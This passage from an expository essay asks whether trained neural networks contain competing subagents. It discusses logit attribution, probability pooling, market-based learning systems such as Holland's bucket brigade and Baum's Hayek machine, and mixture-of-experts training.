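Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi are acceptable if each is less clever than the whole it helps to explain. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers. Each of these consists of simpler homunculi, and so on down to ones that a machine can replace because they only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. Minsky kept his agents mindless for much the same reason. Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, argues that this reduction fails and that the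 homunculus remains. Researchers know that the lowest level of a neural network consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, but they don't know the steps between that arithmetic and the network's behaviour.

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still called the idea "basically right" but regretted having compared the parts to a committee and to machines. He had come to think that neurons compete for the energy and raw materials they need, whereas a computer supplies its circuits with power whatever they do. Even if programs bid for processor time, he wrote, the result is "an orderly queue, not a struggle for life". By this standard, units in a trained network are like the computer's circuits, because a unit that contributes nothing to an answer still runs on the next input, and bidding for influence would not be enough to give a part needs of its own.

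Dennett's defence permits a way of speaking, but critics can reply that speaking this way implies nothing about structure. In a conventional program, the rememberer is a real piece of code because the programmer wrote the program to match the chart. The same chart may predict a trained network's behaviour just as well even if the network has no corresponding parts. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a high score indicates only that a formal model fits the system.

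The reply is fair if someone offers the chart only as a summary of behaviour. It no longer holds if they match the boxes to particular components and predict what disabling one will do, because the chart is then a claim about structure that could turn out to be false.

### Four hard cases

A thermostat inside a building's control system has a clear boundary and responds to results, since it keeps the heater on longer if someone opens a window. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place it on a "knife edge", because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The causal test counts more clearly against agency, because if the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would leave it on and the room would get colder. The larger controller also sets the thermostat's target. The thermostat is therefore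 a module and a drive, but not a subagent. It shows that a system can respond to results without being sensitive to how its outputs produce them.

A machine could contain two complete maze networks, one that always heads for the cheese and one that always heads for the top-right corner. A switch gives control to the cheese network when the cheese is closer than some limit, and to the corner network otherwise. A single network could make the same move as this machine for every possible picture. The two cannot be told apart by their behaviour, so every purely behavioural measure must give them the same score.

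The switched machine and the single network can both be described as having two policies, since anyone can call the single network's behaviour near cheese one policy and its behaviour elsewhere another. The difference is that each policy in the switched machine is complete. When cheese lies close by on the left and the corner is up and to the right, the corner network still computes a move towards the corner, although the move has no effect. If an experimenter forces the switch, the mouse heads for the corner. The single network need not contain anything that specifies what its "corner policy" would do there. Laboratory tests for separateness can investigate whether its internals do.

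On some accounts, a system with two complete policies can still be one agent. Orseau and colleagues compare how well a system's path fits an agent with a goal and how well it fits a *device*, a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. They let the agent change goals with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, because people often change theirs. A machine that rarely switches between two policies would count as one agent that occasionally changes goals. Their method assumes a single system, so it can show whether that system looks like an agent but not how many agents it contains.

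The last case is an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are combined. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained several subnetworks inside one network that each learned the task independently. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the method. The network takes in several images at once and has one output head for each. During training, the images are unrelated, and each head has to classify its own. After training, the network receives copies of one image, and each head makes its own prediction. The subnetworks share the body of the network "without explicit separation", and three or four usually work best.

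Shared weights therefore don't rule out separate computations, and a diagram of the architecture may not show where the boundaries are. Trainers can also adjust how separate the subnetworks are. If they repeat the same image across inputs more often, the subnetworks can share features, and their predictions become more accurate but less diverse. The subnetworks come close to being modules, but classifying an image doesn't make them subagents, because nothing in their task depends on the effects of their answers.

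### What an experiment can settle

For each criterion, an investigator makes some choices and the network then determines the result.

| Criterion | What an experiment inside the network can settle | What the investigator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Whether removing a set of components spares the other functions | Which set to remove, and how much damage to tolerate |
| Own objective | Which result the part pushes towards when two that usually go together come apart | Which goals to compare, and how finely to describe them |
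| Sensitivity to effects | Whether the part's output changes suitably when the input shows different consequences | Which changes to try, and whether the training process belongs to the system |
| World model or planning | Whether activations represent the layout or later steps, and whether altering them alters the part's output | Whether a shared model counts as the part's own |
| Persistence | In which contexts the part is active, and whether its effect stays the same | How many contexts are enough |

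*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goal and what counts as adaptation all depend on commitments that an observer makes beforehand. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse looking for cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. No finite set of mazes excludes every finer description of its goal. Kenton and colleagues found that the results of their own method also depend on the observer's choices. In a common reinforcement learning design, an actor picks actions and a critic estimates the reward that each would bring. Their method identifies two agents when the system is described with detailed variables, but only one when the variables are coarser. They regard both results as accurate.

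The number of subagents in a network may therefore be undefined until someone chooses a level of detail. A narrower claim avoids this problem. If someone claims that forty specific channels push the mouse towards cheese by whatever route is open, other researchers can add walls, move the cheese and check whether the channels' output changes as expected.

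## What counts as a bid in a trained network

The closest thing to a bid in a trained network is the amount a component adds to an action's logit. A transformer's logits are sums of its components' contributions, so researchers can calculate how much each component raises or lowers the logit of any token. This technique is called *direct logit attribution*. A component that adds 1 to the logit of "left" multiplies the odds of "left" against every other option by about 2.7, whatever the other components add.

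Some of these contributions closely resemble votes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer that places digits in a Sudoku-like grid, where certain heads each attend to one region. If a digit already appears in a column, the head responsible lowers the logit of placing that digit there again and raises the logits of missing digits. For a head that tracks columns 4 to 6, the effect was about 1.4 logits, enough to change the odds fourfold, compared with −0.2 in a control.

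Contributions against the eventual answer are common too. In a model that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) analysed, layers 10 and 11 reduced the logit gap favouring the final decision. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured such opposition in eighteen models. At the median, the pushes away from the predicted token totalled seven times the net push towards it, so a net push of 1 typically came from about 8 towards the token and 7 away from it.

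Oskin found little sign of a fierce struggle inside the network. The test compared pairs of contexts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In at least 95 per cent of pairs, the losing token still received a positive net push. Its main promoters gave it between about half and three-quarters of the push they gave it in the context where it won. The other token won because its own promoters pushed harder. Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppressed the losing token but found none, and attributes most of the cancelling pushes to components routinely carrying information between layers. This is a single-author preprint, and many of its detailed figures come from one small model. If the preprint is right, a negative contribution is not in itself a bid against anything.

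### What the sum leaves out

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes straight to the output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit for "left", and a later head reads what it wrote and in response adds 3 to the logit for "right". The first head's direct bid is for "left", but its overall effect favours "right". A component that acts only through later ones has no direct bid, even if the choice depends heavily on it. A conflict may also be resolved before the last layers, in which case only the winning side writes to the logits.

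Later components can also erase what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues studied this in a four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), where some components appear to clear space in the residual stream for new information. If one head adds 3 to the logit for "left" and a later head removes it, attribution shows two equal and opposite bids, even though the later head is only erasing the earlier one's output.

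Removing components is a separate measurement from summing their contributions. If the remaining components did not change their output, removing a set of components would lower the predicted token's logit by the total of that set's contributions. In Oskin's main model, the logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of that total because the remaining components partly compensated, an effect called self-repair.

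*Normalisation* complicates the sum further. Before the last matrix turns the stream into logits, the network subtracts the stream's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Since $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream, the size of each component's bid depends on what all the others wrote. Researchers usually hold $\sigma$ fixed at its observed value. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut on the heads of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It compared each head's attributed contribution with the change in the logit when the head's output was subtracted from the final stream and $\sigma$ was recomputed. On average, the two differed by 49 per cent of the true effect. When the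 model was retrained to work without normalisation, the discrepancy fell to zero and predictions became slightly worse.

Errors of this size need not change a study's conclusions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports a similar check on the components that GPT-2 uses to compare years, and the two methods' results differed only in magnitude.

Normalisation also lets a component influence a choice without bidding for any option. If it writes a large vector that points towards no token, it adds nothing directly to any logit but increases $\sigma$, which shrinks the differences between logits. If two options' logits differ by 2, doubling $\sigma$ halves the difference and lowers the more likely option's probability from 88 to 73 per cent. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" that may work this way, and Baroni and colleagues found them inactive in the versions without normalisation.

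Finally, contributions add up as logits, not as probabilities. Adding 1 to a logit raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a probability of 98 per cent only to 99.3 per cent. The effect of a bid on behaviour therefore depends on how close the contest already is. *IG-Lens* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation with a different attribution method.

### Averaging probabilities or adding logits

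Suppose two parts of a system each have a probability distribution over going left, taking the middle path and going right. Part A strongly favours left, part B strongly favours right, and both find the middle tolerable. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of their probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its part's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one:

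$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o) \qquad\qquad P_{\log}(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

In both rules, the weights $\beta_i$ add up to one, and $Z$ is the rescaling factor. In the last row of the table, each part has a weight of 1, and the weights no longer have to add up to one.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Part B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
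| Linear pooling, equal weights | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Log-probabilities added at full weight | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The middle does well in the last two rows because neither part gives it a very low probability, while each extreme gets a very low one from A or B. The natural logarithms of A's probabilities for left, middle and right are about −0.2, −1.7 and −3.9, and B's are the same in reverse order. They add up to about −3.4 for the middle and −4.1 for each extreme.

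Under linear pooling, the system would behave exactly as if it tossed a coin before each run to decide which part was in charge, and it would go to one extreme or the other in about 82 of 100 runs. Under logarithmic pooling, the middle path would be the most common choice, although at equal weights the two extremes together would still account for 58 runs. If the system always took its top-scoring option instead of sampling, it would choose the middle every time under logarithmic pooling and never under linear pooling.

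The rules also treat strong objections differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that logarithmic pooling, unlike linear pooling, responds strongly when an expert gives an outcome a low probability. Suppose A's probability for right falls from 0.02 to 0.0001 and the difference goes to left. The linear pool's probability for right falls only from 41 to 40 per cent, while the logarithmic pool's falls from 29 to 3 per cent. If A's probability for right were exactly zero, A would have a veto over right in the logarithmic pool.

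A transformer's final sum corresponds to the last row of the table. If one part contributes logits $a$ and another contributes $b$, then

$$\text{softmax}(a + b) \;\propto\; \text{softmax}(a) \times \text{softmax}(b)$$

so adding logits means multiplying probabilities, with each part at full weight. The weights matter when parts share evidence. If something in the picture doubles the odds of left over right for both parts, a logarithmic pool with equal weights doubles the combined odds, but full-weight addition quadruples them. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives the general result: if the weights add up to one, updating the parts on shared evidence and then pooling them gives the same answer as pooling first and updating afterwards.

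Transformers do not always compromise. Addition favours the middle here only because 0.18 exceeds the geometric mean of 0.80 and 0.02, which is about 0.13. If A gave 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, and B the reverse, the extremes would lead under both rules. The layers before the final sum can also compute almost anything, so a transformer can reproduce the linear pool exactly by outputting logits of about −0.9, −1.7 and −0.9. So although a response with two peaks can serve as a laboratory test for separate parts, it needs support from evidence about the network's internals.

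### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues base a theory of subagents on the link between adding logits and logarithmic pooling. They define each subagent as a distribution $P_i$ whose utilities are its log-probabilities. Averaging the subagents' utilities with weights that sum to one, then applying softmax, gives the logarithmic pool.

They then ask whether joining the group is good for a member. A member's welfare is its expected log score, and its gain from joining is

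$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The first term is the member's average score when the pool $P$ determines the outcome, and the second is its average score when the member decides alone. A group has strict unanimous benefit if this difference is positive for every member.

With only two outcomes, both parts cannot gain from pooling. The pooled probability of "left" always lies between those of the two parts. If both parts favour left, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, the pooled probability is about 0.79, so the first part gains and the second loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

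Under linear pooling, the members can never all benefit, however many outcomes there are. An average of different distributions is more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so the weighted total of the members' gains is always negative. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which a member does badly whenever the member randomly put in control has opposite preferences.

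Under logarithmic pooling with three or more outcomes, every member can gain if they all share a strong favourite but have different weak second choices. For example, suppose A gives the middle outcome a probability of 0.899, left 0.1 and right 0.001, and B swaps the values for left and right. The pool then gives the middle about 0.98, and each member's expected log score rises from −0.33 to −0.20. Under linear pooling, both scores would fall to −0.56.

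The theorem shows only that such groups exist. Logarithmic pooling leads to a compromise between parts A and B in the table, but both still lose. Their scores fall from −0.57 to −1.92, slightly better than the −2.00 of linear pooling. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights lets every agent gain, and that a member can gain without its own subagents gaining.

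These results assume a finite set of outcomes, a single choice and no outcome with zero probability. The most questionable assumption is that log score measures welfare. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that training maximises log-probability. But training scores the probability that the whole network gives to the actual next token, not each part by that part's own distribution. The measure also implies, oddly, that a part that gives left a probability of 0.6 because it is unsure would have higher welfare in a group that was certain of left.

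The theorems don't identify subagents in any actual network either. Lee and colleagues state that the components in their decompositions need not correspond to a circuit or persona inside a trained model. This limits what follows from their best-known application, the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to have a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to elicit. They prove that if a benevolent component gains enough weight, while the components aligned with it keep theirs and the model's overall distribution stays nearly the same, then opposed components must gain weight to compensate. This holds for a model that has such components, but the proof doesn't show that real models have them.

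### The triviality objection

The objection to treating added logits as bids goes as follows:

1. A part counts as a bidder if it supplies a number for each option and the bidders' numbers add up to the network's logits.
2. For any logits $z$ and any list of numbers $a$ of the same length, $z = a + (z - a)$.
3. So every network has a pair of bidders on every input, and $a$ can be anything at all.
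4. These networks include ones with no competing parts, such as a network that computes a single simple formula.
5. So the fact that logits can be written as a sum of bids is no evidence that a network contains competing parts.

Some splits even create a spurious conflict. If we split the logits of 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example so that $a$ is (0, 0, 100), the other bidder is (3, 1, −100). Their bids for turning right are large and opposite, which looks like a deadlock, but the network turns right only about 4 per cent of the time.

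Lee and colleagues prove a more general version of the second step. Any distribution without zeros can be written as the logarithmic pool of any chosen number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole. They say this leaves room for an agent to have many different goals, but it also means that no such distribution could be evidence against subagents.

Heads and neurons, unlike $a$, are real parts of the network. Counting only real parts rules out the more arbitrary splits but still leaves many ways to group the components. When Oskin counted the channels of each attention head separately, a median of 53 components supplied 90 per cent of the net push behind a prediction, and 27 per cent of those components belonged to attention. Counting whole heads instead gave 24 components, 45 per cent of them from attention. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026)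 divides the same logit by where in the text the heads got their information. All these divisions are arithmetically correct, and they can also be made in a transformer with random weights.

A better reply is to accept the argument and require that facts independent of the sum determine the decomposition. One such fact is reuse across contexts. A researcher who identifies a part in some situations should be able to predict its contribution in others. The arbitrary split fails this test because nobody can work out $z - a$ for a new input without first running the network to get $z$.

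*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* applies a similar standard to shards. It gives the example of a doughnut-eating shard that has 10 bids when there is a doughnut in the room and 5 when there is one next door, and it leaves open whether to add or multiply the two numbers when both apply. When a reader asked what the theory predicts, the author answered that a shard account of an agent fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behaviour. It also fails if the function doesn't compress the observations, for instance because it only lists the agent's move in each situation.

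Response to ablation, already required of separable mechanisms, is a second independent fact. An arbitrary $a$ has no components that anyone could ablate.

Oskin's measurements suggest that individual components partly meet both standards. Each one tends to supply a steady share of the push towards a given token across contexts, and that share correlates at 0.60 with how far the token's score drops when the component is deleted. Removing a component that supplies less than 5 per cent of the push lowers the score by about a third of a logit, while removing one that supplies more than 15 per cent lowers it by over two logits.

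Larger groupings are less definite. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could produce a prediction when all other components at that position were silenced. Two searches from different starting points often both succeeded, but in a fifth of those cases the two sets had no components in common. Many predictions therefore have no single winning coalition.

Even where the independent facts identify a bidder, they don't show that it has a goal. The components that Oskin could name mostly promote grammatical categories, such as first names or units of measurement. A unit that reliably raises the logits of first names makes a real, measurable bid, but that alone doesn't make it a subagent.

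## How the parts earn influence: separate payments and a single loss

In a system that learns, the size of a part's bid depends on *credit assignment*, which means deciding which parts to strengthen or weaken after a good or bad result. This is hard when the result comes late, as in the maze, where the only reward comes at the end of the run. Some designers dealt with this by having the parts pay one another, so that each part built up a record of profit or loss, which gradient descent does not keep.

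### The bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed systems made of many simple rules that communicate through messages. A rule has a condition and an action. If the current messages satisfy the condition, the rule can post a message of its own, and some messages make the system act on its surroundings. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, gives each rule a number called its strength and makes the eligible rules bid:

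$$\text{bid} = c \times \text{specificity} \times \text{strength}$$

Here $c$ is a constant such as 1/8, and specificity measures how much information the rule's condition requires. Only the highest bidders post their messages. Each winner's bid is subtracted from its strength and added to the strength of the rules whose messages satisfied its condition. When a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment share it equally.

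Suppose rule A sets up rule B, B sets up C, and C's action earns a reward of 40. Each rule bids one-eighth of its strength. The environment triggers A, so A's payment goes to no other rule.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength at the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After one run | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| After two runs | 80 | 83.75 | 136.25 |
| After three runs | 80.47 | 90.31 | 159.22 |

In the first run every bid is 10, so A and B break even and only C gains. C bids 13.75 in the second run, so B profits, and B then bids more in the third run, so A profits too. If the runs continued, all three strengths would approach 320, at which point each rule pays 40 and receives 40.

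No rule needs information about the whole sequence, but credit moves back only one step per run. Holland suggests speeding this up with a general rule that stays active throughout an activity such as going home. This rule shares in the reward at the end, and the next time the activity begins, it passes some of that gain to the rule that started it.

A rule can also benefit from losing an auction. A general rule that is often right may have a more specific rule as its exception. The exception usually outbids it in exactly the cases where the general rule would be wrong, which saves the general rule from paying for a mistake. Both rules are useful even though they compete for control.

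### The Hayek machine

Holland's systems rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable. Eric Baum blamed flaws in their economic rules and designed a replacement. He named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that prices coordinate people without anyone having an overview. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) proposed a mechanism in which the price of using an agent comes to estimate the future reward, and the agent with the highest estimate acts next.

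*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. Each agent is a small computer program with its own wealth. In every auction, each agent simulates what its program would do to the current state of the world, calculates a value for the result, and bids that value, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, carries out its actions, and receives any reward as well as the next winner's bid.

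Agents that become rich enough also create mutated copies of themselves, give the copies starting capital and take a share of their profits. Every agent pays a small tax on its computing time, and the system deletes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

Baum and Durdanovic report the bids in one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a small grid until a marked car can leave. Four agents solved the puzzle in five auctions and earned a reward of 13. The table gives the agents' profits before tax and profit-sharing.

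| Agent | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| a1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| a1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| a1198, which won twice | 27.59 | 26.85 | −0.74 |

The last agent overestimated the final position and lost money, though it made a profit on other puzzles. The four profits add up to 6.25, which is the reward minus the first agent's payment. All the other payments cancel because they go from one agent to another.

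This is *conservation of money*, one of the design's two principles. The other is *property rights*. One agent at a time owns the whole world, and only the owner can act on it, sell it or collect a reward from it. An owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can then make money only by increasing what the whole system earns. Baum and Durdanovic's agents begin as random code and are far from rational, but those that trade badly go broke. Cooperation collapsed when Baum and Durdanovic broke either principle.

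In their main test, the system saw a stack of coloured blocks and had to build a copy from blocks scattered over three other stacks, moving one block at a time. It received a reward only if it announced that it had finished and the copy was correct. The best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, using hundreds of agents in sequence. Although nobody had assigned them roles, the agents fell into three recognisable types: "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added correct ones, and "closers" announced the end.

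The 200-block result depended on a hand-written function that counted the blocks that were already correct. Without it, the system solved stacks of about 50. Another version learned the exact function itself, but after a week of computation it reliably solved only 20-block problems. These were still good results for the time. A neural network that Baum and Durdanovic trained to evaluate positions reached eight blocks with the counting function and four without it, on an easier version of the task.

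Others found the results difficult to reproduce. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, rebuilt the next version of Baum and Durdanovic's system, which used a more powerful programming language. Their system reached stacks of 30 when they supplied five rules known to solve the problem, but typically stalled at stacks of five when it had to discover rules for itself. They had changed several details, so this was not an exact replication, but they reported that keeping the economy stable "still seems to remain an art".

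Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) revive the idea with language models in *Economy of Minds*. They run auctions among agents that all use the same model with different prompts. The model's weights never change, so the economy selects prompts. On a set of mathematics problems, populations of agents limited to short outputs finished at a mean of 43.9 per cent correct across runs, and the best run rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent. The same model working alone without those limits scored 51.9 per cent, so on average the populations did worse than the single unrestricted model.

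The Hayek machine deletes programs that lose money, so the survivors tend to behave as if they were seeking profit. No program contains an instruction to get rich, and having a separate account doesn't imply that an agent in these economies wants money. These agents still come closer to being subagents than Brooks's modules did, because each one simulates the effect of its actions before bidding. If an action stopped leading to a valuable state, and the simulation reflected the change, the agent's bid would fall.

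### Credit without an account

*Backpropagation* is the procedure that calculates the slopes gradient descent needs, working backwards from the output. Wentworth's *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* introduces it with a three-step calculation: $a = \sqrt{x}$, then $b = 1 - 1/(a+1)$, then $c = \ln b$. If $x$ is 4, then $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 2/3. A small change in $b$ changes $c$ by 1.5 times as much, a small change in $a$ changes $b$ by one-ninth as much, and a small change in $x$ changes $a$ by a quarter as much. Multiplying these factors together, starting from the last step, gives the slope of $c$ with respect to each earlier quantity: 1.5 for $b$, about 0.17 for $a$ and about 0.04 for $x$.

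The bucket brigade needed three runs before the first rule in the chain gained anything. Backpropagation goes from the end of a calculation to its beginning in one backward pass, however many steps there are. This requires access to every step and its derivative, whereas Holland's system updates a rule's strength using only that rule's own transactions.

When a unit's output $h$ feeds several later quantities $y_k$, the slopes along all the routes add up:

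$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \left(\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h}\right)\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

A single weight $w$ can therefore serve several functions. Suppose that raising it slightly would reduce the error on one task at a rate of 5 and increase the error on another at a rate of 3. The total slope is −2, so training raises the weight and the second task gets slightly worse. Training does not offset this loss or assign the weight to either task. If the rates were equal, the weight would not change, even if both tasks still had errors.

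In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) consider a market in which agents buy inputs, transform them and sell the results. If an agent knows what its outputs will sell for, the chain rule gives the price it should offer for each input, so prices pass backwards through the market as gradients do through a neural network. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market with one agent per layer can carry out the same calculation as any network of a standard type.

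That proof concerns what the network computes, not how it learns. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that their market trains by payments instead of backpropagation. Being able to describe a network as a market is therefore no more evidence of competing parts than being able to write its logits as a sum of bids. A slope also differs from an income, because gradient descent uses it to change a weight and then, in the simplest version, discards it. A weight can't save a surplus or refuse a change, and it doesn't go bankrupt after a long run of useless contributions.

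Neural networks can also learn by payments, so the difference lies in the learning rule. Kwee and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's "neural bucket brigade", a network in which connections pay one another in "weight substance" and the total is conserved.

### "One loss, therefore no competition"

The lack of separate accounts suggests a simple argument against talk of rival parts:

1. Gradient descent changes every weight so as to lower one shared loss.
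2. So no part of the network has a payoff of its own.
3. Without separate payoffs, no part can gain at another's expense.
4. So the parts of a trained network do not compete.

The opening premise is nearly right, but a step that is too large can raise the loss, and developers of chat models use different losses at different stages. More importantly, the loss is usually an average over many examples, and lowering it on different examples may require opposite changes to the same weight. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, observe that training a single network on different subtasks at different times generally causes strong interference, which leads to slow learning and poor generalisation. A shared loss resolves such conflicts by adding up the slopes, but doesn't prevent them.

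The claim that no part has its own payoff is true of income. It is less clearly true of the error that each part receives, because that depends on how the designer writes the loss. Jacobs and colleagues demonstrated this with a system of several small networks, called experts, that all receive the same input. A *gating network* looks at the input and gives each expert $i$ a share $p_i$, with the shares adding up to one. Earlier systems of this kind blended the experts' outputs $o_i$ and compared the blend with the desired output $d$:

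$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\|^2$$

Suppose the right answer is 10, two experts output 6 and 12, and each has a share of one-half. The blend is 9, which is too low, so training raises both outputs, including the one that is already too high. Each expert learns to make up for the error the others leave, so the experts cooperate and the system tends to use many of them on every case.

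Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert with the right answer separately:

$$E_{\text{separate}} = \sum_i p_i\, \| d - o_i \|^2$$

Now training raises the 6 and lowers the 12. The gating network also learns to give a larger share to any expert whose error is below the weighted average. In the example, the squared errors are 16 and 4 and average 10, so the second expert's share grows. Over time, the system tends to assign each case to a single expert. The experiments used a third formula, which gives the best-fitting expert most of the correction. Here it would give the second expert over 99 per cent of the weight, so that expert would adapt quickly and the first would hardly change.

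The test task was recognising four vowels spoken by 75 people. At first all the experts learned roughly the same compromise. Small differences then grew until some experts concentrated on one pair of similar vowels and others on the other pair. Whether the system had four or eight experts, usually only two or three kept significant influence. The system reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network of similar size, though both were equally accurate on new speakers.

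Every version of this system uses gradient descent on one loss, so parts trained on a single loss can either cooperate or compete, depending on its formula. The system is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which start without the separate experts and gating network that Jacobs and colleagues built in.

### Racing to remove the same error

Even without a gating network, one part can gain at another's expense, because the error that remains to be corrected is limited. Take two paths that carry the same signal to an output that should equal 1. Each path has two weights in succession, so its contribution is their product. If a path's two weights are equal, gradient descent makes its contribution grow in proportion to its current size and to the remaining error:

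$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = 2\,\eta_i\, c_i\,(1 - c_1 - c_2)$$

Here $c_i$ is the contribution of path $i$, and $\eta_i$ is its learning rate. Both contributions start at 0.01, but the first path learns twice as fast. By the time the second contribution has grown about 9.5-fold, the first has grown about 90-fold. The first is then roughly 0.905 and the second 0.095, and both stop growing because no error is left to learn from. The slower path stays small without making a payment or being penalized. The faster path's advantage compounds because each path has two weights in succession. With only one weight in each, the faster path would have ended with about two-thirds of the total.

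*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses learning in simplified networks whose pathways switch on and off with the input. It describes this learning as a race with a bias towards shared representations. A pathway that serves several tasks learns from all of them, so it tends to learn faster than one that serves a single task. The least specialised pathway therefore often wins, whereas someone looking for separate drives might expect the opposite.

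Singh and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, that the same two strategies both compete and cooperate. The small transformers they studied first learned to work out answers from examples in the input. With more training, a strategy that relied largely on information stored in the weights replaced that ability. The two strategies shared some of their circuitry, and in this set-up the first could not emerge quickly unless the second was slowly developing alongside it. They call this mix of competition and cooperation "coopetition". Deleting the shared circuitry to remove one strategy would also damage the other, so competition during training doesn't imply that the competing strategies are modules.

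### Whether built-in modules specialise

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested whether dividing a network into modules is enough to make them specialise, using artificial tasks whose correct division they knew. Modular networks could benefit from a good division of labour, but ordinary end-to-end training generally failed to find the best one.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, likewise found that physical separation does not generally guarantee separate functions. In their small networks, specialisation emerged only when the features of the task were meaningfully separable, and it was more likely when resources were tight. The modules' degree of specialisation also varied over time as information flowed between them.

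Many large language models now contain experts. *Neural Policy Composition from Free Energy Minimization* (Rossi, Centorrino and colleagues, 2025) explains that a dense mixture uses every expert on every input, while a sparse one selects only a few. Language models mostly use the sparse kind and choose experts separately for each token, so the word "expert" is somewhat misleading. Mixtral's developers reported in 2024 that they saw no obvious assignment of experts to topics in their model, an early open one of this type, although the choice of expert partly followed syntax.

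The training loss may be part of the reason. Developers usually add a term that penalises uneven use of the experts, so that none goes unused. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that calculating this term over only a few texts at a time holds back specialisation, because the model then has to spread even a passage of computer code across its experts. When they calculated it over a much larger batch, the experts specialised more by subject. This agrees with what Jacobs and colleagues argued about their error formulas, that the same experts will divide the work differently if the loss changes.

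### Competing for weights and competing for control

Another problem with the conclusion that the parts of a trained network do not compete is that competition can occur at run time without occurring during training, and vice versa. Competition during training determines which computations the weights come to support. Competition at run time, when the finished system is in use, determines which of those computations controls an action.

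The vowel experts competed during training, but Jacobs and colleagues measured their accuracy by averaging the experts' probabilities, weighted by the gating network's shares. This is linear pooling, which doesn't require selecting a single expert. Similarly, the paths in the two-path example competed to reduce the same error, but the slower path still adds its 0.095 to the answer in the same direction as the faster one.

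Economy of Minds deliberately separates the two kinds of competition. During training, auctions choose which agent acts, and payments determine which agents survive. For the final test, Qi and colleagues keep the auctions and switch off payments, rewards and deletion, so the agents still compete for control, but the outcome no longer affects their survival.

The maze network's habits of seeking the cheese and heading for the corner may conflict at run time without having competed much in training. Because the cheese was always near the corner during training, training could strengthen both habits together. They came into serious conflict only when researchers put the cheese somewhere else.

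## Shard theory and the maze-solving network

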